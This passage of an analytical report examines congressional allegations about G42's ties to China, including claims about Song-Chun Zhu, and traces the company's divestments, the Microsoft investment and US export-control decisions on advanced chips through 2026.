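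Xing also pointed out that the university's work is open source. This is a fair answer to a charge of secret transfer, but a weaker one to Jamestown's concern, since Chinese military researchers can use open-source work too. Gallagher asked BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using these connections for "illicit technology transfer", but did not claim that they were.

### Song-Chun Zhu and the press release

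Zhu directed an AI centre at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), until he moved to China in 2020 and set up the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). Gallagher alleges that Zhu did research funded by the Defense Department while belonging to the Thousand Talents plan, a Chinese recruitment programme. Gallagher says the plan requires members to acquire research and technology for the Chinese government.

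Gallagher's main source is a Newsweek investigation, *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* (Tatlow, 2023), which reported that the US government had given at least $30 million in grants for research that Zhu led. He also cites a paper by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which he says labelled Zhu's return to China "problematic" for US national security. CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* is more restrained. It describes an ambitious state project that had recruited about 30 scientists educated at leading American and British universities, and says that such work raises concerns about AI safety and national security, but it does not mention G42.

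Gallagher again relies on the committee's unpublished documents for Zhu's links with G42. He writes that they show joint research with Inception and a decades-long relationship with Xing, including lectures at the same conferences. If the Chinese DarkMatter is really DMAI, little else connects Zhu to G42. Gallagher also wants to stop American research from reaching G42 "via BIGAI", which is odd because research at BIGAI would already be in Beijing, where he fears in the rest of the letter that G42 might send it.

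In its press release, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further than Gallagher's letter. It accused an unnamed Chinese scientist, whose description matches Zhu, of having "stole[n] millions of dollars of American military-funded research" from UCLA, and said the letter raised the concern that he could steal more for G42. In the letter, Gallagher alleges overlapping loyalties and a risk to controlled research, but not theft.

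The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also did not repeat the charge when it had an obvious occasion to do so. On 17 January, Gallagher and other Republican chairs asked UCLA, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department for documents about Zhu's grants. In announcing the inquiry, the committee criticised the agencies' judgement as much as Zhu. It complained that they had kept funding him despite his Chinese ties, and that his former project had received $1.2 million from the Office of Naval Research in 2021, after he had left.

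McKenzie (2024) reports in *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist* that the agencies had already given Newsweek their accounts. The National Science Foundation said it learned of risks from Zhu's foreign affiliations only near the end of his funding. The Defense Department noted that the grants involved many researchers. McKenzie adds that a legal ban on funding participants in "malign" recruitment programmes was not due to begin until August 2024.

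### G42's statement of 11 January

G42 replied two days after the committee published the letter. In its *Statement on the New York Times article and the letter*, G42 "categorically" denied the allegations about its "supposed connections to the Chinese government and their military industrial complex". It acknowledged partnerships with "some Chinese companies", called them standard practice in the industry and said it obeyed all applicable laws. It did not name Huawei or BGI, deny having done business with them, or discuss any of the 13 companies. When The National asked for more, G42 said it could not comment further.

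The company also said that since 2022 its commercial strategy in "the field of advanced technologies" had been to align fully with its US partners "and not to engage with Chinese companies", a claim that outsiders can partly check.

G42's stake in ByteDance is the clearest problem for its denial. G42 reportedly bought the shares in early 2023 and still held them when it issued the statement. Most people would call a $100 million investment in a large AI developer like ByteDance a form of engagement, although G42 could argue that such a small share of the company was a financial investment and involved no exchange of technology.

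BGI is harder to judge, because the known dealings date from 2020. INSS (2024), an Israeli security think tank, wrote in November 2024 that G42 still had connections with BGI, Sinopharm and Tencent, so some relationship with BGI may well have continued through 2023. G42 could plausibly describe supplying Covid tests as routine healthcare, but it would have more trouble excluding genome sequencing from "advanced technologies".

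Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, told the Times that the company first talked to Microsoft about new infrastructure in late 2022 and was still moving away from Chinese hardware in November 2023. G42's statement fits his account if "pursued a commercial strategy" means that the company had started to leave Chinese partners such as Huawei in 2022, but not if it means that the company had stopped working with them by then. The statement did not address which Chinese suppliers still had access to G42's systems, which mattered more for an official deciding on a licence in January 2024.

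### The Chinese and Emirati governments

In November 2023, before Gallagher wrote his letter, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin responded to US concern about G42 by accusing the United States of disrupting Chinese companies' foreign partnerships "on hypothetical pretexts", which he called economic coercion. Global Times reprinted his remarks in its report on the letter, alongside an analyst's view that Washington wanted to frighten other companies away from China. Much of Gallagher's case could reasonably be called hypothetical, although a listing can rest on risk alone.

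The Emirati government dealt with the committee at least partly in private. In July 2024, after a dispute over a congressional staff visit to the region, the UAE embassy said Emirati officials had already met the committee's members and staff several times, according to The Media Line's *UAE Ambassador Obstructs Meetings Between Emirati AI Firm and US Congressional Staffers*. A committee spokesperson replied that the UAE's refusal to allow the staffers' meetings with G42 had led to "even more concerns".

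## What US pressure changed at G42, and what the government decided

The Biden administration had been pressing G42 for at least six months before Gallagher wrote to the Commerce Department. By the end of 2023 the company had privately agreed to scale back in China, which limits how much of its later conduct can be attributed to his letter.

### Private pressure in 2023

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House in June 2023, according to *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant’s Ties to China*. In that meeting and other talks that year, US officials objected to the company's leadership and pushed it to cut its ties with Chinese companies and agencies. William Burns, the CIA director, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo each discussed G42 with the Emiratis on trips to the region, as did Tarun Chhabra, the National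 Security Council's senior director for technology, in Abu Dhabi. US officials told the Emiratis that the UAE had to choose between the United States and China on sensitive new technologies.

They also hinted at sanctions, though it was unclear which kind. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) later revealed that G42 had held talks with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and reached an understanding with it in 2023 that G42 would reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures. Adding G42 to the Entity List was the obvious penalty for BIS to threaten.

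Jonny Gannon, a CIA officer sent to Abu Dhabi that year to assess G42, became part of the negotiation. The Jerusalem Post reports that Emirati officials learned through him what changes Washington expected before it would let G42 have sensitive technology.

When Gallagher complained in January 2024 that BIS had not restricted G42, the department he was writing to already had a private understanding with the company. He may not have known about the understanding, since Bloomberg did not report it until April.

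### What G42 promised in public

In early December 2023, about ten days after the Times article, Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. *‘We cannot work with both sides’* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying, "We are in a position where we have to make a choice." G42 would phase out purchases from Huawei and wind down ties with other Chinese partners that might pose security risks. Xiao also gave a commercial reason, saying Chinese companies were "not leaders" in AI.

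The promise to stop buying servers did not remove those already running. Xiao's remark that G42 "simply cannot do much more" with its former Chinese partners also did not commit it to a complete break. He left the position of BGI, the Chinese genetics company, particularly unclear. The Washington Institute says that G42 partnered with BGI again, on the Emirati Genome Program, in March 2023, the same month that Commerce listed three BGI subsidiaries. Their dealings therefore went beyond the Covid tests of 2020 and continued into the period when G42 says its strategy was not to engage with Chinese companies.

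In February 2024, G42's investment arm, 42XFund, said it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. The fund would not discuss individual deals or the size of its Chinese holdings, but two people familiar with the matter said it had sold its ByteDance shares. On 12 February, Xiao said that G42's Chinese investments "are already divested" and that the company no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024).

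Gallagher welcomed the news on 10 February. "I'm glad to see G42 reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies," he said in a statement quoted by Export Compliance Daily. His letter had barely touched on that step and did not mention ByteDance.

### What the letter can have caused

The letter cannot have caused the understanding with BIS or the December promise on hardware, because both came first. It could have influenced the divestment, which G42 announced five weeks after the letter's date. In July 2024 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party hinted at a connection, writing in its *Letter to NSA on Microsoft's Billion Dollar Partnership with UAE Firm G42* (2024) that G42 announced it had cut ties with some problematic Chinese entities "following" the committee's inquiry. The sequence is correct, but G42 had already agreed with BIS to retreat from China, so it had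 reason to sell even without the letter.

He may have affected the timing. G42's denial of 11 January did not mention any sale of Chinese shares, although a completed sale would have been its best evidence. This suggests that the company finished the divestment, or at least decided to announce it, after the letter appeared. 42XFund did not give the transaction dates, which would settle the matter.

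The letter could also have made the administration's private threat more believable, since G42 now knew that an influential congressman wanted a listing. The Washington Institute takes roughly this view, arguing that combined pressure from Congress and the executive branch, "whether coordinated or not", showed the Emiratis how serious the matter was. It rates this pressure as "similarly effective" to the private talks, in which US officials raised specific concerns about the company directly with the Emiratis. It judges that going after the whole of G42, as Gallagher had asked Commerce to consider, would have been a "nonstarter" because the company was so important to the UAE's AI plans and so close to its rulers.

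### Lunate and the China fund

On 8 July 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund. Sheikh Tahnoon was at the top of both the old and new arrangements. According to Bloomberg, Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company, a listed conglomerate that he chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of the conglomerate and is also G42's parent.

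The Circuit's *Lunate’s $105 billion in assets make it an overnight MENA powerhouse* describes the middle of the ownership chain differently. It says that Lunate belongs to Chimera, which Royal Group owns, and that the sovereign wealth fund ADQ has a stake of unclear size. Sheikh Tahnoon chairs ADQ too, so he was in charge under either account.

The takeover may have been a real exit from China for G42 as a company, but it was not one for its chairman. A G42 subsidiary had previously managed the fund, according to EnterpriseAM, and Lunate planned to hire its own small team. That change could modestly ease concerns about G42 managers dealing with Chinese technology companies while the firm bought American chips, but it did not address concerns about the chairman's financial interests.

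In July, Bloomberg still described 42XFund as having stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com, although the fund had said in February that it had divested from everything in China. Perhaps G42 gave up its interest in the fund while the fund kept its shares. Xiao's statement would then be true of G42, but the fund's own statement would be false.

It is harder to say whether G42 broke its word to BIS. Bloomberg wrote that the move raised questions about the "spirit" of the 2023 deal, and that it was unclear exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets. The transfer to Lunate would be allowed if G42 had promised only that it would hold no Chinese shares itself, but not if it had promised that Sheikh Tahnoon's group would sell them to outsiders. The Senate Banking Democrats cite Bloomberg's article when they write that G42 reportedly tried to "obfuscate" its ties to Beijing, but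 while the article establishes the transfer and the common owner, it doesn't establish that G42 meant to hide those ties.

### Microsoft's investment as an answer to the China concern

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Raimondo helped broker the deal, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf*, and explained its logic by saying "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, which went further than the December promise to stop buying it. It would run its AI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform instead.

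The deal included several safeguards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies accepted a binding security framework, which they had developed in consultation with both governments, The Jerusalem Post reports. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. But Microsoft was now also G42's shareholder and supplier, so it had commercial reasons to avoid a dispute with G42.

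The strongest safeguard was probably the order of the two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict transfers of sensitive technology to G42. Large-scale exports of AI hardware would come only in the second and would need US licences, so the government could still refuse them after seeing how G42 behaved.

Chhabra publicly defended the deal on 24 June 2024, calling it a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). He argued that Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries with a large American military or economic presence, and so had an interest in offering them an alternative to Huawei. Supporters of the policy added that the UAE would turn to China if the United States shut it out.

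Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher at the Select Committee, wrote to Sullivan on 10 July (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They agreed with the aim of limiting Chinese influence, but asked the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for the US intelligence agencies, to assess G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army before the partnership went further. They wanted the assessment to cover the risk of losing research and engineering knowledge as well as hardware, and they wanted the council to share the results with their committees before G42 received any technology. They also asked for a briefing before officials approved the second phase, which they said would need "significantly more robust" protections than the first.

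The two chairmen alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had "active ties" to China-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls. They did not name those entities or give a source. But Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials also doubted that G42 would separate from China completely.

Chhabra was explaining why it was better to have Microsoft than Huawei in Abu Dhabi's data centres, which few people in Washington would dispute. The chairmen were mostly concerned with a different question, whether a company that had replaced its Chinese equipment could now be trusted with the best American chips. Removing Huawei servers closes one route by which technology might leak, but it does not show who G42's customers are or what its affiliates in China are doing.

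### What became of Gallagher's request

Gallagher wanted an explanation from Commerce by 2 February 2024, but Commerce does not appear to have published one. McCaul and Moolenaar recounted his letter in July without mentioning an answer or a listing, although an answer would have been relevant to their case. Commerce could have replied privately.

The Senate Banking Democrats write that G42 has been "under evaluation" for the Entity List. The words they then quote, "for inclusion on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Entity List", match the press release that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued with Gallagher's letter. That release describes only a request to Commerce, so "under evaluation" may not mean that Commerce opened a case.

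There is good evidence that G42 itself stayed off the list, because BIS named it as an approved buyer of advanced chips in July 2026. The evidence is weaker for the 13 linked companies in Gallagher's letter. Later congressional letters and reports on G42 don't mention any of them being listed, although a listing would have been relevant. But a small Chinese company could have been added without attracting much attention, and only checking each name against the list would rule that out.

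The 2023 understanding may explain why the US government did not punish G42. BIS was using the threat of punishment to extract concessions, and it would have lost much of that leverage if it had punished the company while it was making them.

There is also no public sign that the National Intelligence Council delivered the assessment McCaul and Moolenaar wanted. Such documents are usually classified, so the council may have written one that was never made public.

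### From restriction to approval, 2025 and 2026

On 19 November 2025, under President Trump, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. It said the department's Bureau of Industry and Security was "engaging" with G42 about the requirements, so the details may not yet have been settled.

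In February 2026, G42 said it planned to develop an "enhanced assurance framework" for the American chips in its data centres, according to The National (2026). Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to a monitoring system through which US officials could confirm that nobody was using its computing clusters in breach of export rules. He added that G42 had severed its Chinese ties, to the best of his knowledge, after thorough due diligence, TNW reports. If the system works as he described, it would address the rental of computing power to Chinese customers, which officials cannot detect by counting delivered chips.

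BIS then removed the need for individual licences. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the rule, which took effect on 10 July. It allows G42 and Core42, a related company, to receive advanced chips and servers without a licence, on these terms:

- The final recipient and every end user in the transaction must be on BIS's list of approved organisations. Presight and Inception, the two G42 subsidiaries in Abu Dhabi that Gallagher named, are not on it.
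- The approval does not override the controls on dangerous users and uses in part 744 of the export regulations. These include the Entity List, so a listing would still take precedence.
- The approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.
- G42 and Core42 must become US companies by that date or apply to BIS to keep their approved status.

BIS also lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, use an exception that covers some military and dual-use items. The two companies did not receive that exception, and G42's approval covers only computing equipment.

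BIS justified the rule mainly by the UAE's value as an ally. It cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its help in Operation Epic Fury (the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026), and its trade with and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. It also praised the UAE's export controls and said a US export control officer in the country worked with local authorities to prevent diversion. The published reasons contain no finding about G42's past dealings with China.

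In a partisan report of June 2026, the Senate Banking Democrats had already objected that the administration approved chips for G42 despite its Chinese ties. They also noted that an entity linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before the inauguration. Xiao later joined World Liberty's board. The Democrats say this raises "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme, but they do not show that the purchase led to the favourable decisions that followed. Helberg rejected the suggestion at the February hearing, saying that the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway.

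Their objection to the July rule has somewhat better support on security grounds. Commerce's career staff had warned against giving the UAE such broad access, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which cites three former officials and two other people. Freifeld (2026) points out in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is also the only country in its new group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. In a letter of 5 August published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Commerce for any analysis of whether Chinese military or intelligence bodies could gain access to G42's chips.

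By September, G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, TNW writes, citing Bloomberg. G42 declined to comment, and nobody had made a final decision.

In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security acted on the rental problem it had left open in 2023. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) classes this as an end-use control, which G42's approval does not override. G42's suppliers would therefore probably need licences again if it rented out computing power to Chinese companies on that scale.
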